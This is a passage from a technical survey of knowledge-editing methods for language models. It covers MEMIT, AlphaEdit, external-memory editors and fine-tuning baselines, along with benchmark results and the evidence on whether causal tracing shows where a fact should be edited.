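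The next step fits new weights. Assume again that W is already the least-squares fit for the old pairs, so that WC = VKᵀ. If the new pairs join the old ones in the same sum of squared errors, the updated matrix W + Δ must satisfy

(W + Δ)(C + K₁K₁ᵀ) = VKᵀ + V₁K₁ᵀ.

Subtracting the first equation removes the unknown old values, as it did for ROME, and leaves

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

This is MEMIT's closed form. The inverse contains both the old and the new keys, so fitting one new fact can make the update fit the other new facts less well and preserve the old ones less well.

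The scale of C cancels out in ROME but matters in MEMIT, which sets C to λ times the average of kkᵀ over a sample of ordinary keys. A typical λ is 15,000, which has the same effect as if the matrix already held 15,000 associations, each with the same weight as one new fact. A larger λ preserves old associations better but stores the new facts less exactly.

In the worked example from the ROME section, the edit should make the key (1, 1) return (3, 1). With the same W and C, MEMIT's formula changes the first row of W by (0.22, 0.89), whereas ROME's changes it by (0.4, 1.6).

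| Key | Before | After ROME | After MEMIT's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited key (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (2.11, 1) |
| Common key (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1.4, 0) | (1.22, 0) |
| Rare key (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.6, 1) | (0.89, 1) |

For a single fact, MEMIT's update is ROME's update multiplied by a number below 1, here 0.56. The edit moves 56% of the way to its target and disturbs the other keys 56% as much as ROME's edit does.

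MEMIT makes up for some of this shortfall by spreading the change over several layers. It works upwards from the lowest layer, and at layer *l* it sets the MLP module the task of contributing

(z − h) / (L − l + 1),

where L is the highest layer in the range and h is the current hidden state at L. In GPT-J, layer 3 should supply a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and layer 8 all that is left by then. MEMIT recalculates the keys and the gap after each layer, so if layer 3 delivers less than its share, the higher layers take over the difference. Spreading also keeps the change to each matrix small, which earlier work had linked to less damage.

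### Results for 10,000 facts

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* tests MEMIT on batches of up to 10,000 facts. For CounterFact, it first removes conflicting requests, in which two edits give the same subject and relation different objects. It compares MEMIT with MEND, ROME applied one fact after another, and fine-tuning with weight decay, a penalty that limits how far the weights can move.

| Model and editor | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Overall | Fluency |
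|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 | 622.4 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 | 293.9 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 23.1 | 618.4 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 589.6 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 | 619.9 |
| GPT-NeoX, unedited | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 | 23.7 | 620.4 |
| MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 82.0 | 606.4 |

MEND's specificity was high because it left the model almost unchanged. ROME's three scores of about 50 are at chance level on CounterFact's lenient test. Fine-tuning stored the facts but badly degraded the text the model generated.

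The methods ranked similarly on the strict zsRE test. After 10,000 edits, MEMIT gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of the reworded ones, and accuracy on unrelated questions barely changed, at 26.6%. For very small batches, ROME still generalised better but was slightly less specific, which the paper attributes to ROME's exact constraint.

MEMIT took 7.44 hours to write the 10,000 facts, partly because it searched for the target states one by one. These searches are independent, so a better implementation could run them in parallel.

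Some relations were harder to edit than others. In tests that edited 300 facts of one relation at a time, every method had trouble changing the sport an athlete plays. Mixing two relations in one batch made little difference. With up to 700 facts, MEMIT scored close to the average of its scores on the two relations separately.

### Edits that miss or overshoot

PMET, a variant of MEMIT, sets the target differently. MEMIT's target state includes contributions from both attention and MLP modules, but MEMIT changes only MLP weights, so the MLP weights have to produce the whole difference. PMET searches for an ideal attention output and an ideal MLP output together, then uses only the MLP output to update the weights. According to Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, the reasoning is that attention holds general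 patterns that a change to one fact doesn't need to alter.

Baghel and colleagues compared MEMIT and PMET on batches of 1,000 CounterFact edits, using the strict form of efficacy. The benefit of PMET depended on the model. On Llama 2 7B, PMET reached 94.33% efficacy and 76.33% specificity, compared with 91.67% and 29.33% for MEMIT. On GPT-2 XL, PMET's efficacy was 21.67%, compared with 79.00% for MEMIT. On GPT-J, the two methods were nearly equal.

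Editing several facts about the same subject causes a different problem, because the key contains no information about a relation that comes later in the prompt. An edit to the Space Needle's city and an edit to its architect therefore have almost the same key but different target values. When the keys are identical, the least-squares solution moves the output toward the average of the two values, which may express neither fact. MEMIT-Merge instead searches for one value that produces all the target objects for that subject, each after its own prompt, so the key has only one target.

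Baghel and colleagues call an edit that fails to take hold UnderEdit, and an edit that changes neighbouring facts OverEdit. They trace UnderEdit mainly to the weight update, because the target states are good but the new weights don't reproduce them closely enough. To fix this, they repeat the whole procedure on the edited model until the target object's average perplexity (one divided by its probability) under the actual weights is within 1 of its average under the target states.

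On GPT-2 XL, four rounds of editing raised MEMIT's efficacy from 79.00% to 99.67%, and ten rounds raised PMET's from 21.67% to 99.33%. Specificity fell, from 75.00% to 68.67% for MEMIT, because each round strengthens the new fact without protecting neighbouring facts. On Llama 2, however, a second round of MEMIT cut efficacy from 91.67% to 14.33% and raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 42 to more than 9,000.

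To reduce OverEdit, Baghel and colleagues include a neighbouring fact in the search for the target state. For example, one CounterFact edit changes the maker of the iPad from Apple to Honda, but Apple should remain the maker of the iPhone 11. Their search adds the same vector δ to the hidden state for the iPhone prompt and penalises any drop in the probability of "Apple". The resulting δ makes "Honda" probable for the iPad and does little harm if it also affects the iPhone.

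On GPT-2 XL, this raised MEMIT's specificity from 52% to 86% and lowered generalisation from 38% to 36%. Each record needs at least two usable neighbours, one for editing and one for testing, so only 739 CounterFact records qualified for this model. The method failed in one setting, where Baghel and colleagues combined it with PMET on Llama 2 and efficacy dropped from 96% to 62%.

### Facts that arrive one after another

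MEMIT assumes that all the new facts are available together, but in practice corrections arrive over time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to edit 2,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J one at a time. ROME lost almost three times as many of the earlier edits as MEMIT did, but MEMIT's efficacy was lower and its specificity declined steadily.

Batch and sequential editing can give very different results. Liu and colleagues edited Llama 3 8B both ways on CounterFact. In sequential editing, MEMIT failed after 2,000 edits, with sharp drops in editing success and general language ability. Batch editing still worked after 10,000 edits.

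One reason is that plain MEMIT forgets its own history. The matrix C describes the keys that the model had before any editing, so when a second update arrives, nothing in the formula protects the facts from the first. Later methods add the keys of earlier edits to C. Liu and colleagues go further and derive a sequential rule that gives exactly the same weights as one large batch. With v and k as the value and key of the new fact, their rule can be written as

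W_new = W + λ₁(v − Wk)kᵀA⁻¹,

where A is a running sum of the old keys' statistics and kkᵀ for every edited key, including the new one, and λ₁ is the weight given to new facts. The rule needs only A, the current weights and the new pair, so an editor doesn't have to store all the earlier pairs.

Liu and colleagues also prove upper limits on how much the weights can grow. The limit rises linearly with the number of edits if the method ignores earlier edits, and logarithmically if it adds their keys to C. With the batch-equivalent rule, the limit doesn't depend on the number of edits. These worst-case limits assume that keys and errors stay bounded. The rule is equivalent to batch editing only in exact arithmetic, because rounding errors can build up over a long sequence of edits.

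### AlphaEdit

AlphaEdit restricts updates to directions that existing keys don't use. Liu and colleagues relate it to earlier methods by giving separate weights to the two parts of MEMIT's objective, one for new facts and one for old facts. If the weight on new facts grows without limit, the result is an exact method such as ROME or EMMET. If the weight on old facts grows without limit, the update can't change the output for any old key, as in AlphaEdit.

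Let P be the matrix that projects a vector onto the null space of the old keys, the set of directions at right angles to all of them. AlphaEdit's update is

Δ = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + αI)⁻¹,

where K_p holds the keys of earlier edits, I is the identity matrix and α is a small number that keeps the update from growing too large. Every such Δ satisfies Δ = ΔP. For an old key k, Pk = 0, so Δk = ΔPk = 0, and the matrix returns the same output as before the edit.

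In the two-input example, suppose that ordinary keys lie only along the first axis. Then P keeps the second component of a key and discards the first. With α close to zero, the update adds twice the second component to the first output. The edited key (1, 1) then produces the intended output, (3, 1), and the output for the common key (1, 0) does not change.

The guarantee requires some directions to be unused. Keys in a real model rarely leave any direction completely unused, so AlphaEdit treats directions that the sampled keys hardly use as unused. The layer's outputs for old keys then change slightly, and its outputs for keys missing from the sample may change more. If a new fact's key lies almost entirely in heavily used directions, little of the key remains for the update to use.

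AlphaEdit's results vary sharply between models. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 3,000 CounterFact edits in each of three models. AlphaEdit stored 94.27% of the edits in Llama 3 8B, 32.17% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 6.67% in Mistral 7B. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues on Llama 3, AlphaEdit did much better than MEMIT for the first 2,000 sequential edits, then failed.

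Later training can also undo the edits. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) fine-tuned edited models on unrelated data, which reduced editing performance in nearly every setting. AlphaEdit's null-space constraint gave no protection, because ordinary fine-tuning isn't subject to it and can write new content into the same directions. In one of the odd exceptions, full fine-tuning raised the success rate by 3.37 percentage points after MEMIT had written 1,000 facts into GPT-2 XL.

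### SERAC, GRACE and WISE

External-memory methods avoid interference between edits by leaving the original weights unchanged, but they need an extra component to determine whether a stored edit applies to each input.

- SERAC relies on its trained classifier, which compares each input with the text of the stored edits.
- GRACE stores each edit as a key and a value at one layer. The key is the hidden state that the editing prompt produced, and the value is a vector trained to give the target object. When a new input's hidden state falls within a set radius of a stored key, the stored value replaces the layer's output.
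- WISE makes a copy of one MLP weight matrix and trains the new facts into the copy. For each input it measures how far the outputs of the two matrices differ. A large difference suggests that the input concerns an edited fact, so the model uses the copy.

A small radius in GRACE protects unrelated questions but misses rewordings. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, found that GRACE left every neighbouring answer in CounterFact intact on three models but stored none of the edits. Singh attributes this to keys that rarely match paraphrases. But GRACE also scored zero on the editing prompt itself, which should match its own key, so the set-up may have been faulty.

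WISE showed the opposite pattern in his tests. On 2,000 separate CounterFact edits in Qwen 2.5 7B, it scored 100% on efficacy and specificity and 85.5% on generalisation. On GPT-J, generalisation was only 44.2%. In a smaller test on GPT-J, the software's own check counted 141 of 147 edits as successful, but the model gave the new answer in only 66.67% of cases because it didn't always switch to the copy. The copy also has limited capacity. When Yang and colleagues wrote 3,000 facts into it, the edited models gave the new answer in 4.17% to 38.03% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

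### Do better scope decisions help?

Singh tried to improve the scope decision but got a negative result. His editor, INLAY, stores each answer in a table and, when a question matches an entry, raises the scores of that answer's tokens as the model writes. On MQuAKE-CF, a dataset of multi-step questions, a fixed gate for deciding whether an edit applied lowered accuracy by up to 15.87 points. Singh then trained a predictor to estimate how reliable each match was, which raised accuracy by 15.9 points in two of the dataset's three settings.

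To find out how much a better choice of action could improve INLAY's results, he tested every action on 1,689 questions from CounterFact, WikiUpdate and MQuAKE-CF. For each question, INLAY could recite the stored answer, let the model reason over the retrieved text, or ignore the edit. The edits came as clean facts, running text, or facts extracted from text, which made nine combinations of dataset and format. He then compared an ideal router, which always picks the best action for each question, with a fixed rule that recites the answer when the edit is a clean fact and otherwise lets the model reason over the text.

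The trained predictor and the fixed rule had identical accuracy in all nine combinations, and 78.74% overall. Ignoring the edit gave the right answer to only 19 questions, and another action also gave the right answer to each of them. The predictor's gain came from switching off a harmful gate, and the fixed rule achieved the same gain without training.

This is because every question asks about a fact that an edit has changed, so the old answer is always wrong and a system gains nothing by recognising that no edit applies. Singh tested this by deleting the relevant edit for half the questions. The ideal router then scored 4.2 points higher than the fixed rule, and ignoring the edit was the only correct action for 52 questions.

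Singh's finding holds for the questions about edited facts, which these benchmarks use to report success, but his conclusion that current benchmarks can't measure scope decisions at all goes too far. The old answer is the correct one for CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, and INLAY's score of 82.6% on them for GPT-J shows that it sometimes applies an edit where it shouldn't. Singh worked alone and used one retrieval system, and each of the three MQuAKE-CF settings had only 63 questions. Deleting edits is also an artificial way to create questions that no edit covers.

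### Fine-tuning as a rival

Editing papers have long used fine-tuning as a weak baseline. Fine-tuning scored well above both ROME and MEND in the 10,000-fact test on zsRE, an early sign that treating it as weak might be unfair. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* suggested that fine-tuning did better because it applied its objective to the facts only once, whereas ROME changed the weights again for every fact.

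Yang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning's poor reputation comes from how researchers set it up. Editing studies usually train on one fact until the model has learned it and then move on to the next, which they call depth-first training, and later facts overwrite earlier ones. Normal fine-tuning is breadth-first, meaning that it goes through the whole set of facts many times in small shuffled groups.

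They switched four fine-tuning methods from one order to the other and kept everything else the same. With 1,000 zsRE facts in Llama 3 8B, FT-M's success rate rose from 75.3% to 99.7%, and that of AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, rose from 3.8% to 90.5%. The other two methods hardly improved. One trains only on the last token of each answer, and the other allows too few weights to change. Averaging the gradient over larger groups of facts then reduced the damage to general abilities, but also lowered generalisation somewhat.

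Their own method, LocFT-BF, trains breadth-first and updates only one layer or one matrix. In Llama 3 this is the second MLP matrix of layer 22, the same type of matrix that ROME edits. They compared it with six other editors on 3,000 facts from each of three datasets. The table shows part of the zsRE results. General ability is the average score on five standard tasks, including mathematics and translation.

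| Model and editor | Efficacy | Generalisation | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | – | – | 57.26 |
| MEMIT | 26.23 | 23.30 | 25.67 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.50 | 40.57 | 54.71 |
| LocFT-BF | 98.97 | 75.83 | 57.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, unedited | – | – | 58.52 |
| MEMIT | 39.57 | 32.10 | 47.87 |
| AlphaEdit | 2.70 | 2.33 | 16.31 |
| LocFT-BF | 98.87 | 74.37 | 59.07 |

LocFT-BF had the highest efficacy in all nine combinations of model and dataset, on average 33.72 points above the next best method. Its generalisation was less consistent. On CounterFact with Llama 3, it scored 33.23%, below AlphaEdit's 39.90% and MEMIT's 48.47%. Each edit took less than a second, compared with roughly 10 seconds for MEMIT. LocFT-BF also wrote 100,000 zsRE facts into Qwen 2.5 72B, which has 72 billion weights. The model retained 99.80% of them, and its general ability score fell only from 64.84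 to 62.54.

The comparison favours fine-tuning in one respect, because breadth-first training goes over the whole set of facts repeatedly, although the test is meant to represent facts that arrive in a stream. Yang and colleagues answer that training takes little compute, so a developer can add each new fact to the collection and train again, or collect new facts into small groups first. Even so, the difference between batch and sequential editing may explain part of the gap, since MEMIT, which failed after 2,000 sequential edits in tests by Liu and colleagues, handled 10,000 in a single batch.

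Fine-tuning can also work with text that doesn't fit a fact tuple. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) used its method FT-UKE to train models on passages of ordinary prose in batches of 1, 10, 50 and 100. FT-UKE stayed accurate at all four sizes and had little effect on other answers, while a version based on AdaLoRA lost accuracy quickly as the batches grew.

The main results for LocFT-BF do not include a specificity score. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) repeated the 3,000-edit test with the same layers and training order, and measured specificity as the share of answers to unrelated prompts that did not change. They found the following on Llama 3 8B.

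| Editor | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact generalisation | CounterFact specificity | zsRE specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 80.33 | 59.40 | 15.80 | 36.10 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.77 | 55.83 | 1.87 | 51.24 |
| KLOD | 99.70 | 47.37 | 44.75 | 86.47 |

LocFT-BF changed nearly every neighbouring answer in CounterFact. On zsRE, where the unrelated questions have little in common with the edits, it preserved more of the unrelated answers than AlphaEdit did. After 3,000 CounterFact edits with LocFT-BF, Llama 3's score for general ability fell from 62.11 to 41.92 in Jeong and colleagues' test, but only from 57.26 to 57.13 in Yang and colleagues' test. The two papers' efficacy and generalisation scores are not comparable because they were measured differently. Jeong and colleagues give the model the correct earlier tokens of an answer when they score the next one, which can inflate the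 results, while Yang and colleagues let the model write the answer unaided.

Their own method, KLOD, is also a form of fine-tuning, but it stops pushing once the new answer is probable enough. Ordinary training keeps rewarding a higher probability all the way to 100%. KLOD replaces this with the loss

max(0, log(α/(1 − α)) − log(p/(1 − p))),

where p is the probability of the next token of the target answer and α is 0.85. The loss is zero as soon as p reaches 85%. Two further terms keep the relative probabilities of all other tokens, and the model's predictions within the prompt, close to those of the unedited model.

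KLOD preserved far more of the neighbouring answers than LocFT-BF, although more than half of them still changed. On Llama 3, it generalised less well, scoring 47.37% compared with 55.83% for LocFT-BF. On Qwen 2.5 7B, KLOD raised generalisation from 55.20% to 68.10% and specificity from 8.13% to 29.45%. The threshold α is a minimum, so the loss does not lower an answer's probability if it is already above 85%.

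## Does finding where a fact is stored show where to edit it?

In GPT-2 XL, causal tracing pointed to the MLP modules of the middle layers at the subject's last token, and ROME's edits generalised best in the same place. Meng and colleagues concluded that the model stores its facts there. That conclusion combines three claims that need separate evidence:

- causal tracing finds hidden states that matter for recalling a fact;
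- the weights at that place hold the fact;
- tracing shows where to edit.

Meng and colleagues averaged both the tracing effects and the edit scores over many facts. These averages can peak at the same layer even if, for each individual fact, the layer with the strongest tracing effect is no better to edit than its neighbours.

### How well tracing finds the states that matter

Other methods of locating recall support the first claim. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* studies models that fill in hidden words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, it compares tracing with a gradient-based method and with switching off MLP modules. All three identified the same layers and the same token.

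The location is less stable for a single fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) traced differently worded prompts about the same fact in GPT-2 XL. For the Eiffel Tower's location, the peak was at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording. For the Space Needle, it moved from layer 18 to layer 14. These are a few examples, not a statistical test, but they make it hard to name one layer where a fact is stored.

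Further training can also move the peak. *Moir* (2026) traces three model families before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. In Qwen3, the peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14. Tracing is therefore good evidence about which states matter on average in one version of a model, but weaker evidence about a particular fact.

### The fact-by-fact test

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the third claim on individual facts. For each of 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and measured the tracing effect as the share of the lost probability that this recovered.

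They then edited each fact with ROME at layer 6, the default for GPT-J, and separately at eight other layers ranging from the first to the last. Their main score was the rise in the target object's probability divided by the largest possible rise. If an edit raises the probability of "Paris" from 1% to 90%, the score is 89/99, or about 0.90.

Causal tracing located many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit in GPT-J. The tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 for some facts and in layers 16 to 20 for others. ROME edits at layer 6 still scored 99% on average. At that layer, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

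Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in edit success each factor could predict. The choice of layer alone predicted 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. The tracing effect alone predicted 1.6%.

The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks because ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variation is probably the gap between the last layer and the rest, which leaves little for tracing to predict. Two other results left more to explain, and tracing still explained almost none of it. With MEMIT, the layer predicted only 67.7% of the variation, and tracing again added 0.1 points. When the score came from reworded prompts, the layer predicted 27.9% of the variation in ROME's success, and tracing added 2.4 points.

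The result also held on the zsRE dataset, in the GPT-2 XL model, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by setting module outputs to zero instead of adding noise. It held even for the 74 facts whose tracing effect was concentrated in a few layers, the cases where tracing should have been most useful.

### Edits that resemble tracing more closely

Because tracing examines a fact the model already knows and ROME writes a new one, Hase and colleagues designed four other editing problems that are closer to tracing. They tested each problem with ROME, with MEMIT over five layers, and with constrained fine-tuning of one layer and of five. The table uses their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The last two columns show the percentage of variation predicted by the layer alone, and by the layer and the tracing effect together.

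| Editing problem | Goal of the edit | ROME | Fine-tuning, five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the usual problem) | Make "Sweden" probable | 94.7 → 94.8 | 77.5 → 77.7 |
| Tracing reversal | Make the answer that the model gives under noise probable | 29.4 → 31.0 | 75.1 → 75.2 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" improbable | 85.7 → 85.8 | 69.8 → 70.0 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 88.0 → 88.0 | 42.4 → 43.6 |
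| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" probable while noise corrupts the subject | 42.2 → 42.5 | 63.4 → 66.6 |

Tracing added at most 0.3 points for erasure with any of the four methods, even though knowing a fact's location should help most when the aim is to remove what is there. The largest gain, 3.2 points, came from fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input as tracing and has little practical use.

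Tracing might predict editing success poorly because a fact is stored in several layers while the edit changes only one. MEMIT spreads each edit over a range of layers, which would reduce this mismatch. Hase and colleagues tested this explanation by matching the five edited layers to the five layers restored in tracing, but the link between tracing results and editing success grew no stronger. MEMIT's good results therefore don't show that tracing found the right layers.

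The study covers short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights. Hase and colleagues warn that larger models and other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

### Why an edit works in another layer

When an edited layer adds a vector at "Needle", the vector stays in the hidden state, and attention in later layers can copy it to the end of the prompt. An edit can therefore succeed without removing "Seattle" from whichever layers supply it, as long as it adds enough evidence for "Paris" to outweigh them.

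ROME searches for a value vector that makes the model answer "Paris", and it can find one at almost any layer the developer chooses. The last layer is an exception, most likely because no later attention layer can carry the change from the subject to the end of the prompt.

Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some happen to do so, which would let one edited layer override what five or ten others have contributed. But they note that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages its performance, so it ought to matter where information enters. Meng and colleagues, by contrast, had assumed that reordering layers changes little. Hase and colleagues leave the question open.

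Benz and colleagues give an example consistent with overriding. They converted GPT-2 XL's hidden state after each layer into a ranking of possible next words. For Elon Musk's birthplace, "South" (for South Africa) first became the unedited model's top-ranked word at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was the top-ranked word by layer 24. If the edit had simply replaced the old fact where it was stored, the new answer should have appeared at about the same depth as the old one.

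### Whether the weights hold the fact

Researchers often check a proposed location by editing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested how much evidence this check provides. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B instead of single facts, and edited attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module.

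Alpaca-7B has 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method selects the 16 whose outputs best separate true answers from false ones, then adds a fixed vector to each of those outputs. Wang and Veitch found that this made answers more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This suggested that truthfulness was located in the selected heads.

Wang and Veitch then searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads by training a rank-one update on pairs of true and false answers. With these stronger edits, the random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to fine-tuning with no restriction on the heads. The researchers also edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these each matched the unrestricted fine-tuning, and none of the five would have scored highly under the original selection method.

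A successful edit therefore shows that one place in the model can control a behaviour, but other places may control it too. The selected heads did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may have some special role in what the model knows. Truthfulness is also much broader than a single fact about a tower, and it may be easier to steer from many places.

The better evidence that MLP weights store facts comes from an experiment that involves no editing. Meng and colleagues froze the MLP outputs and found that restoring clean states from low layers no longer helped the model recall the fact. This shows that the MLP modules take part in recall in GPT-2 XL, but not that any one weight matrix holds a given fact. The result also may not hold for every model, because Choe and colleagues found that early attention mattered more than MLPs in Qwen 2.5, with the effect concentrated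 in the fourth layer. MLP storage of facts is therefore plausible for some models but unproven as a general rule.

### Tracing as a guide to the layer

Tracing could still be a useful rule of thumb, because a developer usually needs only one good layer for a whole model. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* finds that a single layer works nearly as well as the best layer for each fact. When r-ROME edited zsRE facts in GPT-2 XL at the best fixed layer, efficacy was 99.93%, compared with 100% when each fact had its own best layer. The gap was wider on WikiBio, a set of biographies, at 82.56% against 88.97%. The best layers were similar across datasets but differed between models.

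The same paper compares ways of choosing that layer. Its own method, Layer Gradient Analysis, computes two gradients for each layer, one for the old answer and one for the new. It multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products over a sample of edits, and picks the layer with the largest total, because a large total guarantees, to a first approximation, that a small weight change can make the new answer more probable. The table gives the overall scores on zsRE, which average the rescaled scores for efficacy, generalisation, specificity and portability.

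| Model | Random layers | Chosen by tracing | Chosen by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 63.5 | 69.4 | 71.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 83.1 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 70.9 | 75.1 | 78.2 |

Tracing beat the random choice, which averages only three layers per model, but usually lost to gradients. This is compatible with Hase and colleagues' result. Averaged tracing tends to pick early or middle layers, where ROME works well for most facts, but it doesn't predict which facts will be easy to edit there. It can also pick a layer that is much less effective than the best one. In Gemma 3, the layer it picked had an efficacy of 85.81% on zsRE, while the best fixed layer reached 97.63%.

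The best layer to edit also depends on the developer's goal. On zsRE in GPT-2 XL, the best layer was 19 for efficacy, 17 for generalisation, 29 for portability and 47 for specificity. Layer 47 is the last layer, and an edit there probably preserves other answers because it changes so little.

In Mamba, tracing only partly predicted where edits would work. A Mamba block has one matrix that feeds the path carrying information from earlier tokens, one that feeds a gate, and one that produces the block's output. Sen Sharma and colleagues tried ROME on each matrix across all layers, using 2,000 CounterFact records. Tracing suggested that the gate most resembled a transformer's MLP module, because its effect, though weak, was mostly at the subject's last token. However, edits to the gate matrix failed abruptly at some middle layers, and edits to the output matrix worked best. Tracing was a better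 guide to where editing stops working well. Restoring clean states at the subject's last token helped only up to layer 46, and edits to the gate and output matrices generalised less well after about layer 43.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that the correlation between tracing and editing results across layers was 0.98 in one diffusion model, LLaDA, and 0.33 in the other, Dream. In Dream, edits kept working well beyond the layers that tracing identified. These correlations compare layer averages, so the high figure for LLaDA does not contradict the fact-by-fact result in GPT-J.

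Tracing relations instead of subjects has not given a better guide to where to edit. Li, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT*, asked a GPT model to name the relation between two things in a given sentence. Their tracing led them to edit layer 5 instead of ROME's layer 17. On reworded questions, the model edited at layer 5 favoured the new relation in 41.07% of 560 cases, compared with 40.71% for layer 17, a difference of two cases, and 39.29% with no edit. The edits also treated the word "relation" as the subject, so they may reveal little about how a model stores the link between two particular things.

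Tracing may be more useful for editing rules, because one rule can take several forms. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traces formulas and verbal descriptions of rules to layers 2 to 4 of GPT-J, and instances of the same rules to layers 13 to 15. Its method edits the two ranges separately.

For some editors, the choice of layers hardly matters. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests a trained editor on Gemma 3 with both images and text. Editing the last three layers gave an efficacy of 94.77%, and editing the layers chosen by tracing gave 95.22%. Tracing helped more on a finer-grained test of generalisation, scoring 75.01% against 70.90% for the last three layers.

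A developer can also skip tracing and try each layer on a small sample of edits. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tracing sometimes took as long as this direct search, while the gradient method was roughly 30 to 60 times faster. The sample can come from a different dataset than the planned edits. Choosing layers on another dataset instead of the same one changed efficacy by an average of only 1.8 percentage points, and sometimes raised it.

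## Does the model draw the consequences of an edited fact?

A ROME edit at almost any layer makes the model give the new answer to the prompt used for the edit, but the model is less likely to use the new fact the more a question differs from that prompt.

### Rewordings and free text

Many editing papers use tests that make it easier for the model to score well. Suppose an edit names Horacio Coppola as the husband of the photographer Grete Stern. The usual test supplies "Horacio" before it scores "Coppola", a practice called teacher forcing. It also cuts the output to the length of the target answer and gives credit for partial matches.

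*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared this test with a more realistic one. The researchers built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering datasets, and edited only the answers that a model had got wrong. In the realistic test, the prompt includes a task instruction, the model writes the whole answer and decides when to stop, and another language model judges the result. The table shows the scores for single edits in Llama 3 8B. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and ROME here refers to the corrected version, r-ROME.

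| Editor | Editing prompt, usual test | Editing prompt, realistic test | Rewording, usual test | Rewording, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 56.0 | 98.8 | 57.6 |
| ROME | 98.7 | 69.1 | 86.5 | 57.0 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 | 88.6 | 56.6 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 1.8 | 36.6 | 10.3 |
| WISE | 91.0 | 12.1 | 87.6 | 13.8 |

Across six editors and three models, the average score on the editing prompt fell from 95.6% to 38.9%. New questions were not the main cause of the drop, because scores on zsRE and CounterFact also fell sharply.

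The largest losses came from letting the model stop by itself. On 3,000 of the questions, with a task instruction in the prompt, ROME's answers were right 78.3% of the time when the researchers cut them to the target's length and 55.6% of the time when they did not. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then repeated his name over and over. Part of the drop therefore reflects a failure to end the answer rather than to store the fact, although a user would still see the whole answer.

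The change of prompt hurt GRACE most, because a task instruction in front of the question changes the hidden state that GRACE compares with its stored keys. With teacher forcing still on, the instruction alone cut its score from 99.8% to 41.2%. A similar mismatch may also explain the zero that Singh recorded for GRACE on the editing prompt.

### The same fact in reverse

Meng and colleagues noted that a ROME edit works in only one direction, and the update formula shows why. The edit's effect on a key k is proportional to (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk. In the Space Needle edit, k* comes from the token "Needle", which the prompt "A famous tower in Paris is the" doesn't contain. If the keys from "tower" and "Paris" have little in common with k*, then (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk is close to zero and the output hardly changes.

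The extreme case occurs in the two-input memory from the ROME section, where C⁻¹k* was (0.25, 1). The dot product of this vector with the key (4, −1) is 0.25 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 0, so the edited matrix returns the same output for that key as before the edit.

A developer who wants the reverse statement has to write it as a separate fact with Paris as the subject. The developer also has to edit Seattle, because the model may still name the Space Needle when asked for a famous tower there. These reverse facts also fit badly into a tuple with one correct object, since Paris has more than one famous tower.

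An edit can also fail when a prompt uses another name for the subject, because a different name produces a different key. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* cites earlier tests in which ROME edits often failed to carry over to synonyms.

### RippleEdits: facts that follow from the edit

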